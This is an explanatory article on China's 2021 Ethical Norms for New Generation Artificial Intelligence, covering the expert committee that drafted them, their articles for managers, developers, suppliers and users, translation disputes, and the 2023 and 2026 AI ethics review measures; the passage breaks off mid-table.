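# China's 2021 Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence and the Tsinghua scholars behind them

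## The committee and how it drafted the norms

The Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (新一代人工智能伦理规范) are 25 articles on AI ethics that China's National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee issued on 25 September 2021. They apply to people and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI. Some English translations use the title "Code of Ethics" or "Ethics Specifications". The committee works under China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), and its chair is Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Norms are soft law, meaning published standards of conduct that carry no legal penalty. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted in its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that they contain neither a method of enforcement nor punishments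 for violators.

### From the 2017 plan to the committee

According to the Norms' preamble, the committee wrote them to carry out a 2017 national AI plan and to add detail to principles it had published in 2019.

The State Council, China's cabinet, completed the plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July, according to the translated notice in *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which is why both dates circulate. China Justice Observer (2017) summarises the plan's goals in three steps: Chinese AI was to keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025, and lead the world in theory, technology and application by 2030. These goals are industrial, but the plan also insists that the state manage AI's technical and social attributes together, as *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development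 of AI in China*, a survey co-written by the later committee member Huang Tiejun, points out.

In November 2017 MOST held a meeting to launch the plan, and two bodies came out of it. Ben Murphy, who leads translation at CSET, describes both in *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. The Promotion Office, made up of representatives of 15 ministries and commissions, carries out the plan. The Strategic Advisory Committee had 27 members, including Xue Lan. Most were academics, and five came from industry. So Xue was already advising the government on how to develop AI more than a year before taking charge of the body that would write ethical norms for it.

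Sources disagree about when the committee began. Liu (2019) dates it to February 2019 in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, as does Shen in *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*, published in the South China Morning Post. *Translation* (2019), from the Washington think tank New America, gives March and cites Xue Lan. Two dates in *Ethical A.I. in China*, a set of lecture slides by the doctoral student Pingjing Yang, seem to explain the difference. Xue was appointed on 15 February, and the committee first met on 26 March. Murphy adds that the Promotion Office held its annual work conference on 15 February, so the office probably launched the committee there.

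Sources also disagree about who founded the committee. New America and Shen name MOST, while the official introduction to the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), the Chinese text of the 2019 Principles, names the Promotion Office. The difference matters little, since MOST led the plan that the office exists to carry out. It matters more that the part of government that promotes AI also set up the body that wrote the ethical norms for it. The official introduction gives "healthy development" of AI as the first reason for creating the committee, ahead of research on legal, ethical and social problems and work on global governance.

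### The members

New America listed seven committee members in June 2019. Five worked at universities or in state research: Xue Lan (Tsinghua University), Li Renhan (Shanghai University), Huang Tiejun (Peking University), Gao Qiqi (East China University of Political Science and Law) and Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences). The other two came from companies: Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of the computer-vision firm Megvii. Yang gives Li's affiliation as Shanghai Jiao Tong University, but Liu, who quoted Li in 2019, also gives it as Shanghai University.

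China Daily's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* described the committee as a board of experts from universities and research institutions, which leaves out the two members from JD.com and Megvii. Both companies supply AI products and would have to follow whatever the committee wrote for suppliers. The two members knew what a company could do in practice, but their seats also gave their firms a say in their own standards. They held two of the committee's seven seats, too few to control it, and there is no public record of what either argued for. None of the seven members came from a consumer group, a trade union or any other body representing the people on whom AI is used.

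Yang's slides place two people who were not on the list at the committee's first meeting: Li Meng of MOST and Kai-Fu Lee, the AI scientist and investor who runs Sinovation Ventures. New America mentions only that Lee reportedly wrote recommendations for that meeting, though he may well have done both.

The committee signed the Norms as a body, without names, so it is uncertain whether the same seven people were still members in September 2021. Xue was still its director when the Norms came out. Zeng's membership also seems to have continued. *Advisory and Working Groups*, from the brain-inspired AI project BrainCog, dates it "2019-" with no closing year, and SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a conference biography, still had Zeng on the committee's board in April 2025. There is no comparable evidence for the other five. The 2019 list is therefore the best available guide to who was on the committee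 when it drafted the Norms, but it is unconfirmed.

### Xue Lan and the Tsinghua bodies

Xue Lan earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. *Lan Xue*, a biography published by Schwarzman College, Tsinghua University, lists crisis management, global governance, and science and innovation policy as Xue's main research fields. Xue is now dean of Schwarzman College and a counsellor of the State Council, the body that issued the 2017 plan. As a policy adviser with long access to government, Xue had a stake in the Norms when later commenting on them.

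Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management is the university's faculty for government and administration. Xue held senior posts there from 2000 to 2018, first as associate dean and finally as dean. The school kept its tie to AI governance at Tsinghua after Xue moved to Schwarzman College, because at least one of its professors is also a deputy director of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

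Xue directs that institute, which publishes research reports and runs an annual International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum. The Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University's *Academic Committee* lists the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell and Gao Wen, who lectured China's Politburo on AI in October 2018. According to Carnegie Council's *Yi Zeng*, Zeng is a chief scientist at the institute, so two of the committee's seven members hold posts there. But no published account credits the institute or the school with drafting any part of the Norms, and Xue was the only member from Tsinghua on the 2019 list.

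### The 2019 Principles

The committee published its first document, the Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence, subtitled "Develop Responsible Artificial Intelligence", on 17 June 2019. If Yang's date for the first meeting is right, the Principles took less than twelve weeks. The committee could draw on two recent documents. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had released its Beijing AI Principles on 28 May, and the Carnegie Council credits Zeng with leading the work on those. Three days later, an industry alliance had published a draft pledge on self-discipline.

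The eight principles, in New America's translation of their titles, are:

1. Harmony and friendliness. AI should serve human well-being and conform to human values, and nobody should abuse it.
2. Fairness and justice. Developers should remove bias and discrimination from data, algorithms and products.
3. Inclusivity and sharing. AI should narrow regional gaps and the digital divide, and companies should not build data or platform monopolies.
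4. Respect for privacy. People have a right to know about and choose how others use their data, and a way to withdraw permission.
5. Security and controllability. Systems should become more transparent, explainable and reliable, and by degrees open to audit and supervision.
6. Shared responsibility. An accountability mechanism should settle what developers, users and beneficiaries each answer for.
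7. Open collaboration. Countries should cooperate across borders towards a common framework, with respect for each country's own approach.
8. Agile governance. Regulators should adjust rules as the technology develops, deal with risks as they arise, and keep studying the risks of more advanced AI.

The Principles take up about two pages. They are addressed to "various parties related to AI development" and, apart from the sixth principle, barely distinguish a developer's duties from a user's. Dou (2020) reported in *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says* that, a year later, Xue wanted companies to be more active in strengthening their own norms, especially on user privacy. The Norms followed twenty-seven months after the Principles. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the German think tank Merics, told Shen that they were the Chinese government's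 first specification on AI ethics, and that it had previously issued only "high-level principles".

### How the committee drafted the Norms

The official account of the drafting is part of one sentence in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), the notice that China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published with the text. MOST wrote that the Norms had gone through a study of the issues (专题调研), concentrated drafting (集中起草) and a request for opinions (意见征询). It added that the drafters had taken full account of concerns across society about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness.

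In the Chinese original of this passage, the words "general rules, ethical norms for specific activities, and organization and implementation" list what the Norms contain. CSET's English translation presents them as further concerns of the public, which can mislead readers into thinking that people commented on the document chapter by chapter. The ministry named four worries but did not say who had voiced them or how.

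According to the official introduction to the 2019 Principles, the committee collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted many parties. Zhang Xu, a deputy director in MOST's strategic planning department, described the same three steps to reporters, according to Technology Times. MOST's notice on the Norms doesn't mention an online call for suggestions. The committee may have held one, since the list of steps in the Chinese text ends with "and so on" (等), but nothing in the notice shows that the public could comment on the Norms before they were published.

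MOST also did not say who wrote the first version, whom the committee consulted, or what changed as a result. No draft of the Norms appears to be public, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the changes. Chinese authorities do sometimes publish drafts. Yang notes that a consultation paper for a broader policy on science and technology ethics came out on 28 July 2021, two months before the Norms.

Without drafts, the best evidence of how the drafters worked is a comparison of the finished text with the 2019 Principles. Under the fifth principle, AI systems were gradually to become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. The drafters expanded this list in an article for developers, keeping the four words in the same order and adding "verifiable" and "predictable". Agile governance, the last item in a 2019 list meant for everyone, became the first duty listed for those who manage AI.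 The Norms have no direct equivalent of the 2019 commitment to keep studying the risks of "increasingly advanced AI". Their article on risk covers the potential risks of AI development in general.

Other members have added little about the process. Zeng is the most visible of them, and Yang's slides list both the Principles and the Norms among the texts to which Zeng's research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed. The centre announced the Norms in English in *The Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, China*, but did not describe its contribution. Zeng had also belonged since 2020 to the expert group on AI ethics at UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, and so contributed to two ethics texts over the same period. Either text could easily have influenced the other, though no one has documented that it did.

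Zeng's recorded remarks from 2019 are about the content of the Principles. Zeng told Liu that many companies pursue "human-centric" AI, whereas China wanted to promote harmony between people and ecology. Technology Times reported that Zeng praised the Principles for their attention to long-term research. That praise fits the eighth principle's sentence on more advanced AI, but it is at most a hint about who argued for that sentence.

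### The release

Xue Lan presented the Norms on the morning of 25 September 2021 at a plenary session of the Zhongguancun Forum, a science and technology conference in Beijing. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Five Major Innovation Achievements Released at 2021 ZGC Forum* (2021) lists the other four items on the programme: a ranking of science cities with Beijing in first place, a refrigerator for quantum computing research, a superconducting quantum chip, and an index of innovation hubs that Tsinghua had compiled with the publisher Springer Nature. Li's (2021) report for People's Daily Online, *中关村论坛发布五项重大创新成果 北京连续四年蝉联全球科研城市首位*, led with the city ranking and gave the Norms a paragraph in the middle.

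In *薛澜*, an interview on the site of Schwarzman College, Tsinghua University, Xue explained that the forum was chosen because it would give the text its widest reach. MOST posted the full Norms on its website the following afternoon, a Sunday. They had taken effect on publication, and under Article 23 the committee that wrote them also interprets them and guides their implementation.

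## What the norms ask of managers, developers, suppliers and users

The Norms have six chapters. The first contains general provisions (Articles 1–4), the next four each cover one kind of activity, and the last, a short one, covers implementation. Article 3 sets six basic requirements for everyone. The committee added 18 specific ones: five for management (Articles 5–9), four for research and development (10–13), four for supply (14–17) and five for use (18–22).

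Article 2 groups people by what they do, whatever kind of organisation they belong to. In the text published by China's Ministry of Science and Technology, management mainly means strategic planning, making and carrying out policies, regulations and technical standards, allocating resources, and supervision. Research and development covers scientific research, technology development and product development. Supply means producing, running and selling AI products and services, and use means buying, consuming and operating them. One organisation can fall into several groups. An online shop that builds a recommendation system and runs it for customers is both a developer and a supplier, and if it buys a chatbot from another firm, it is also a user.

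CSET's translation uses "operations" under supply and "operation" under use, which can confuse English readers. The Chinese uses two different words, 运营 (running a service as a business) and 操作 (working a machine or program).

### The six basic requirements

Under Article 3, everyone who works with AI must:

1. Advance human well-being. They should put the public interest first, respect human rights and follow national or regional ethics.
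2. Promote fairness. They should share AI's benefits across society and offer alternatives to vulnerable people who need them.
3. Protect privacy and security. They must respect people's rights to know about and consent to the use of their data, and must not steal, alter or leak it.
4. Keep AI controllable and trustworthy.
5. Strengthen accountability. Humans bear the final responsibility, and nobody should evade an investigation.
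6. Improve ethical literacy. They should learn about AI ethics, and neither underestimate nor exaggerate the risks.

The fourth requirement contains the most concrete rights in the document. Humans may choose whether to accept an AI service, and they may leave an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system at any time. The Chinese text gives these rights to 人类, "humans" or "humankind", so it is unclear whether a single customer could insist on halting a system that thousands of others use. Later articles support the first two rights. Suppliers must offer a simple way out of an AI mode (Article 16), and users must respect other people's right not to use AI (Article 19). The nearest support for the right to suspend a system is Article 17, which requires suppliers to be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in accordance with the law. That phrase seems to describe an authority or a business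 customer more than a member of the public.

Two English translations change the meaning of this passage. The Chinese verb for halting a system is 中止, to suspend, which leaves open the possibility of restarting it. CSET translates this as "terminate", for which the usual Chinese word would be 终止. *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, correctly uses "suspend" but adds "meaningful" to the original's "human control". In debates about autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" requires more than a person pressing a button to approve the machine's choice. The committee may well have wanted real control, but it did not write that standard into the text.

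AGORA took its English text from the website of Zeng Yi's research centre. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*, Zeng also helped produce the Chinese and English versions of the 2019 Principles. The extra word could reflect how one member understood the article, or just a translator's habit.

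### Managers

AGORA labels the Norms as applying mainly to the private sector. That is true of most articles, but five cover planning, rule-making and supervision, which are largely the work of the state.

Four of the five articles on managers consist mostly of aims. Managers should practise agile governance, stay realistic and not chase quick results (Article 5). They should follow AI rules themselves and respond to public concerns (Article 6), monitor risks and set up early warnings (Article 8), and take account of everyone with an interest in AI (Article 9). Article 9 also encourages them to use a variety of AI technologies to address economic and social problems.

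Article 7 is stricter, requiring managing bodies to define the limits of their powers and the conditions and procedures for using them. They must respect people's privacy, freedom, dignity and safety, and the article prohibits any improper use of power that harms the lawful rights of people or organisations. The summary in China Justice Observer's *China Issues Code of Ethics for New-Generation AI* (2021) obscures these limits on power by giving the heading as "correct exercise and use of rights". The character 权 in the heading can mean either a right or a power, but the article uses 权力, which means power.

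Kaushik (2022), in *AI Ethics*, compared the Norms with China's human rights record, including facial recognition that tracks Uyghurs and emotion-detection software in Xinjiang. On a plain reading, Article 7 covers both practices. But its prohibition protects only "lawful" rights and interests, and the committee gave no test for deciding what is improper, so an official with legal authority for the surveillance could claim to be complying.

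### Developers

Under Article 10, developers should restrain themselves, build ethics into every stage of their work, review their own projects and not take part in unethical research. AGORA translates the term for self-review (自我审查) as "self-censorship". The Chinese term can mean that elsewhere, but here it appears beside self-restraint and self-management in research. The same word, 审查, appears three articles later in "ethics review", which AGORA translates correctly. A developer who read only the English might think the committee wanted researchers to keep quiet, when it wanted them to check their projects. The committee did not specify what they should check for, or require anyone outside the team to take part.

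Under Article 11, developers must strictly follow data laws and standards, and should make their data more complete, timely, consistent and accurate. Under Article 12, they should make systems more transparent and explainable, and gradually make them auditable, so that someone else can examine how a system works and trace what it did. The word "gradually" (逐步) weakens this considerably. The article sets no date, lists no records to keep and names no auditor, so a company whose system nobody can yet explain could still say it was making progress. Under Article 13, developers should strengthen ethics review when they collect data and write algorithms, consider people's differing needs, and avoid possible bias.

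The committee was gentler with developers than with the other groups. Chinese drafters usually mark an outright ban with 不得 (must not), 禁止 (prohibit) or 严禁 (strictly prohibit). Outside the headings, these words occur twelve times in the Norms. Three are in Article 3, one is in the chapter on management, and four each are in the chapters on supply and use. None are in the chapter on research and development, where the closest wording is the milder "do not engage in" that Article 10 applies to unethical research.

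### Suppliers

Article 14 requires suppliers to obey market rules and respect intellectual property, and forbids them from using data or platform monopolies to disrupt orderly competition. A company may therefore hold more data than all its rivals combined, as long as it does not use that position, for example, to shut them out of the market. The committee did not specify a market share or any other measure of disruption. Article 15 forbids selling products that fall short of quality standards, but does not name the standards.

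Article 16, the closest the Norms come to a consumer charter, says suppliers should tell users clearly that a product contains AI, state what it can and cannot do, and provide a simple way to turn the AI mode on or off. They must not obstruct equal use. Rebecca Arcesati, the Merics analyst, told Shen that the Norms were "a clear message to tech giants" whose business depends on recommendation algorithms. The off switch supports this reading, since a video app that profiles viewers to choose clips would need one. But the Norms never mention recommendation algorithms, and Article 16 does not require the app to work as well with the AI turned off.

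Under Article 17, suppliers should study and draw up emergency mechanisms and plans for compensating losses. They should also monitor their systems, respond promptly to users' feedback and guard against systemic failures. The article sets no minimum payment or deadline, and does not require suppliers to set money aside.

China's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines with similar duties in May 2026. According to SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026), providers should guarantee a right to opt out and set up emergency intervention, while regulators can consult the guidelines but have no duties under them.

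### Users

Users should assess a product before they adopt it (Article 18), find out what it is suitable for and avoid misusing it (19), and learn the skills needed to operate it and handle emergencies (22). Under Article 21 they should also report security flaws, gaps in the law and outdated regulation, and help to solve the problem. The committee wrote the same duties for individuals and institutions, though they ask a lot of someone using a photo app and make more sense for a bank or a government office.

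Article 20 has the harshest language in the Norms. It prohibits using AI products that break laws, ethics or standards, and using any AI product for illegal activity. It strictly forbids users from endangering national security, public safety or safety in production, or harming the public interest. Shen described the article as forbidding AI from "severely endangering" security, which suggests that lesser dangers are acceptable. In the Chinese term 严禁 ("strictly forbid"), however, the adverb modifies "forbid" rather than "endanger".

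### Changes from the 2019 Principles

In the Norms the committee gave many of the 2019 points to a particular group, and often changed the wording as it did so.

| Subject | 2019 Principles | Norms | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Eliminate it, from data collection through to application | Avoid possible bias in data and algorithms; strive for non-discrimination | Developers (13) |
| Monopolies | Avoid data and platform monopolies | Must not use them to disrupt competition | Suppliers (14) |
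| Right to know | Tell people about possible risks and effects | Tell users that AI is in use, and its functions and limits | Suppliers (16) |
| Abuse | Prohibit it | Avoid it; prohibit malicious use | Users (19, 20) |

The Norms are more specific than the Principles but not always stricter. The rule on monopolies uses a firmer verb but has a narrower target, and the commitments on bias and abuse are weaker than in the Principles. The text of the Principles from China's Ministry of Science and Technology also called for better ways to withdraw consent to the use of personal data and for efforts to close the digital divide, neither of which the Norms mention.

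Much of the rest is new. The 2019 Principles had no limits on officials' power, no right to suspend a system, no emergency or compensation plans, and no statement that humans bear final responsibility. The Principles also refer to the "rights and interests of humankind" (人类权益), while the Norms use the standard term for human rights (人权). This change does not show in English because New America and China Daily had both already translated the earlier phrase as "human rights".

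In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, Fung and Etienne (2021) also compare the 2019 Principles with those of the European Union's expert group on AI. Both documents call for fairness, privacy and transparency, but Fung and Etienne argue that people who agree on these words may still understand them differently, because their moral traditions and aims differ. They also contrast a Chinese emphasis on what AI should promote with a European emphasis on what it must not do.

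That contrast fits the Norms less well. The 2019 Principles contain one outright prohibition, on abuse and malicious use, while the 2021 Norms contain twelve. Fung and Etienne also relied on China Daily's English version of the Principles, in which developers should eliminate bias "as much as possible". The Chinese text is firmer on this point because it has no such qualification.

Their main argument holds up better. Fairness in Article 3 of the Norms is largely about sharing AI's benefits and giving people equal opportunities. A European reader who expected a rule against discrimination would find it only in Article 13, as something developers should strive for. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, gives another example, connecting the Norms' "human–computer harmony" and "self-reflection" with Confucian thought, in which harmony is a continuing effort to reconcile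 differences rather than agreement. The drafters may have had a more recent source, though. As Di Toro also notes, President Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society" from 2004, and harmony remains part of China's official vocabulary.

### A hospital buys a diagnostic system

Suppose a county hospital buys software that marks possible tumours on chest scans. The regulator is the National Medical Products Administration, which approves medical devices, and Articles 5–9 apply to its work. It should watch for risks and have a warning system (Article 8), and its inspectors must not use their position to obtain patients' records without authority (Article 7). The Norms don't specify how many missed tumours should set off a warning.

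Device regulation is more exact than the Norms. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* dates the requirement for clinical trial data on AI diagnostic software to 2015. According to *Artificial intelligence in Chinese healthcare*, a 2023 guideline also specifies performance measures and how to calculate the number of cases a trial needs. *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025* counted 59 approved AI devices by mid-2023, all in Class III, which has the strictest review. The Norms therefore add little to the accuracy requirements that a tumour detector already has to meet.

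The norms could matter more for software outside the device rules. According to *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, the regulator's definition of AI medical software covers programs that use data from medical devices, such as CT images, alone or with other information. A chatbot that uses only a patient's description of the symptoms seems to fall outside that definition.

The developer may have trained the software mostly on scans from large city hospitals, so that it performs worse on the county's older machines. Its data should have been more complete under Article 11, and it should have considered hospitals with different needs under Article 13. Under Article 10 the team should have reviewed its own work, and under Article 12 it should be moving towards a system that others can audit. But the Norms do not specify how large a gap in accuracy counts as bias, so the team could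 review itself, decide the gap was acceptable, and break no clear rule.

The vendor has more definite duties. It should tell the hospital that the product uses AI and state its limits, for instance that nobody has tested it on children (Article 16). It must not sell the software if it fails the applicable quality standards (15), or use control of the hospital's scans to disrupt competition from other vendors (14). It should also have an emergency plan and a compensation plan (17). Article 17 does not specify how much the vendor owes if the software misses a tumour, or whether it should pay the hospital or the patient.

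The hospital and its doctors are both users, since one buys the system and the others operate it. The hospital should assess the software before buying it (18). The doctors should learn to use it properly (22), keep to its intended purpose and respect the wishes of a patient who refuses it (19). If they notice that it is missing tumours, they should report the fault (21), and Article 3 allows people to suspend the system while the vendor investigates. CSET's translation uses "terminate", which would suggest shutting it down for good. Article 3 also makes humans ultimately responsible, but does not specify whether that means the radiologist who trusted the software, the hospital that chose it or the developer that trained it.

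The norms also leave unclear who must tell the patient about the AI. Article 16 protects "users". Patients may count as users, because Article 2 counts consumption as use, and the hospital would then be a supplier that has to inform them. If only the hospital and its doctors are users, the vendor only has to inform them, and no article requires anyone to tell the patient. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* discusses a similar difficulty in Chinese medical law, the challenge that AI poses to physicians' duty to inform.

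In the survey behind *Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI*, more than 67% of physicians expressed strong concern about data security and privacy leaks, and unclear accountability was another main worry. The study reported that 37.5% of hospitals lacked standard procedures for AI ethics review. In those hospitals, the assessment that Article 18 calls for could depend on who approves the purchase.

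## From voluntary norms to required ethics review

The Norms are still voluntary, with no penalties for ignoring them. In the last chapter, Article 24 allows government departments, companies, universities and associations to write more specific rules based on them, and Article 25 provides for revising the Norms as society and AI develop.

Two policy databases describe the legal status of the Norms differently. AGORA lists them as "proposed" and not yet enacted, while the OECD's entry, *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*, lists them as active and non-binding. The OECD's description is more accurate, because "proposed" suggests a draft awaiting approval and the Norms have applied since the day they came out. AGORA may lack a category for a text that took effect without becoming law.

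The committee does not seem to have revised the Norms or published an official interpretation of them. The text dates from the year before ChatGPT's release and does not mention generative AI.

At least one local government has built on the Norms. In December 2024 Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued a guideline on ethics review, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), that cites the Norms as one of its bases. Its list of activities that need review includes AI management, development, supply and use, which it defines in almost the same words as the Norms. The list goes further than the national rules, which mainly cover research and development. The guideline took effect on 1 February 2025, though Article 27 describes it as general guidance.

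### The rules of 2022 and 2023

National policy on ethics review developed separately and covered all of science. In March 2022 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a set of opinions, which in China are policy instructions to lower levels of government. CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) translates them. Organisations working in fields such as medicine and AI were to set up ethics committees, and outside experts were to check the reviews of high-risk projects. Violators could lose funding, awards and professional certifications, or be temporarily barred from government-funded research. These sanctions would hurt a university more than a company that takes no public money.

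The opinions also called on officials to "promote the upgrading of important S&T ethics norms into laws and regulations" between 2021 and 2025. The opinions did not name the AI Norms, but they show that turning voluntary norms into binding law was official policy within six months of the Norms' release.

The procedure came a year and a half later, in the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review. China's Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies signed them on 7 September 2023, and the ministry published them on 8 October. Under Article 4, an organisation working in life sciences, medicine or AI must have an ethics committee if its research touches "ethically sensitive fields" (科技伦理敏感领域). Other organisations may set one up if they need it. The article does not list the sensitive fields, so an AI company has some room to decide that its research doesn't touch one.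 Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024) singled out two new features in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, an official list of risky activities and a second review by experts for projects with larger ethical risks.

### The 2026 Measures and their dates

The 2026 Measures apply this system to AI. In *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, Zhu (2026) reports that Wu Qi of the Pangoal Institution, a Chinese think tank, described them as the country's first specialised regulation on AI ethics review. MIIT, the industry ministry, is now the main author and also interprets the text. MOST, the ministry behind the Norms, coordinates science ethics as a whole.

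The trial measures were drafted more openly than the Norms. A consultation began on 7 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026). The draft is still available for comparison.

Sources give four dates for the final text:

- 20 March 2026 is the date on the official notice, which GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) reproduces in English.
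- 1 April is the release date in Trivium China's *New AI ethics review rules include "high-risk" activity list* (2026).
- 2 April is when the ministries made the notice public, according to GMT8 Press.
- 3 April is when MIIT announced the rules to the press, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported.

The ministries most likely adopted the Measures on 20 March and published them on 2 April. Trivium's date is a day earlier than the other sources support. Article 37 puts the Measures into force on the day of issue (印发), and a reprint of the Chinese text, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), gives that day as 20 March. Strictly speaking, they therefore applied for almost two weeks before they were public. The lawyers Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, treat 2 April as the date of both publication and effect, which is more practical for a company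 that could not have known about the Measures earlier.

### Who needs a committee

Article 2 of the Measures covers AI research and technology development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. It also covers any other activity for which a law or national rule requires an AI ethics review. The Measures therefore mainly bind developers, who faced the lightest demands of the four groups in the Norms. Selling or using a finished AI product does not by itself require a review.

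Article 9 makes universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for reviewing their own AI projects. It requires committees "in accordance with" Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which includes a condition about sensitive fields. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) is therefore too broad in concluding that all organisations developing AI must set up a committee. Under Article 12, organisations without a committee can send a project to a service centre, a new kind of body that local governments or ministries may set up to review projects for others. So a small company may be able to do without a committee, but it still needs a review if its project falls under Article 2.

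A committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The Measures leave other membership rules to the 2023 text. Chongqing's guideline, which draws on the same text, requires at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. Outside members matter because the committee belongs to the organisation whose projects it reviews. Article 9 requires the organisation to protect the committee's independence, but the organisation also pays for the committee's staff and offices.

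### How a review works

An ordinary review has six steps:

1. The project leader applies. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, test methods, expected products and intended users. It also contains a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a written promise to follow ethical rules.
2. The committee or service centre decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use.
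3. At least five members meet, with the different kinds of expert present. They may invite advisers, who cannot vote.
4. They decide within 30 calendar days of accepting the application. They can approve the project, send it back for revision and another review, or reject it. Complex cases may take longer, but the committee must state the new deadline.
5. An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal. If the grounds are good enough, the committee decides again within seven working days.
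6. After approval, the committee checks the project again, generally at least once every 12 months. It can suspend or end the project if the risks have changed.

English summaries get two of these steps slightly wrong. Geopolitechs translates the middle option in the fourth step as "approval after modification", but the Chinese (修改后再审) means that the revised project must go through review again. Chongqing's guideline offers both approval after modification and another review. In *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), SESEC, which monitors Chinese standards for European industry, gives five as the typical minimum size of a committee, but five is the minimum attendance at a meeting.

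The appeal is the weakest part of the procedure, since it goes back to the committee or centre that made the decision. Only applicants can appeal, so people whom the system might harm cannot challenge an approval this way, although Article 31 requires organisations and authorities to provide channels for reporting violations.

Two committee members can handle a simplified review when the risks are no greater than those of daily life, when an approved plan changes only slightly, or when a follow-up finds no major changes. If either has doubts, or they disagree, the project goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours.

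### Second reviews for high-risk projects

An annex lists three kinds of project that need a second review by experts from outside the committee:

- human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

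The committee must first give preliminary approval. Companies owned by the central government, and universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, then apply to the ministry in charge. Everyone else applies to the province. The experts examine whether the first review followed the rules and reached a reasonable judgement, and they report within 30 days. The committee bases its final decision on their opinion and follows up at least every six months. A service centre may organise the second review, but not for a project it reviewed the first time.

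Article 26 exempts a project from the second review if it is already subject to registration, filing or approval under rules such as those on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and if that process includes an ethics check. In its official explanation of the Measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展*, MIIT (2026) says that this reduces the burden on companies.

The exemption could cover much of the public opinion category. Recommendation services with influence over public opinion must already file their algorithms and undergo a security assessment, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). If the authorities count ethics as part of that process, the developer needs only its own committee's approval. Geopolitechs says companies must submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm, but no article of the Measures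 requires this.

### Penalties and the pilot

As SESEC points out, the Measures have no penalties of their own. Article 32 refers to the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, along with "relevant provisions". A company that mishandled personal data during a project would clearly break one of these laws. It is less clear what would happen to a company that broke none of them but never held a review.

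Organisations must register their committees and high-risk projects on a national platform and submit reports every year. Officials can use these records to see who is complying, but an organisation that ignores the Measures entirely would not appear in them.

On 9 May 2026 MIIT announced a pilot to test the system. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the pilot covers provinces that already have national pilot zones for AI. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), each province nominated one or two cities, which were to set up committees and service centres and review real projects from 1 June to 30 November. Provincial authorities were to conduct at least three expert reviews. MIIT also wanted more than five technical standards and a database of risk cases, and promised successful regions publicity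 and preferential funding.

The Measures, already in force throughout mainland China, required companies to hold ethics reviews, and the pilot was meant to build the institutions needed to carry out that requirement. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) instead describes the pilot itself as requiring the reviews. Yan's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that on 26 August MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin said multiple cities were being organised to hold reviews. The pilot was almost half over by then, and Xin's wording suggests that some cities were still getting started. No results appear to be public yet.

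### The Norms and the 2026 criteria

Article 15 of the Measures lists six subjects for reviewers to examine. Five of them correspond to requirements in Article 3 of the Norms.

| Requirement in the Norms | What reviewers examine under the 2026 Measures |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value; whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Fairness | Choice of training data; steps against bias and "algorithmic exploitation" |
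| Privacy and security | Protection of private data during collection, storage and use |
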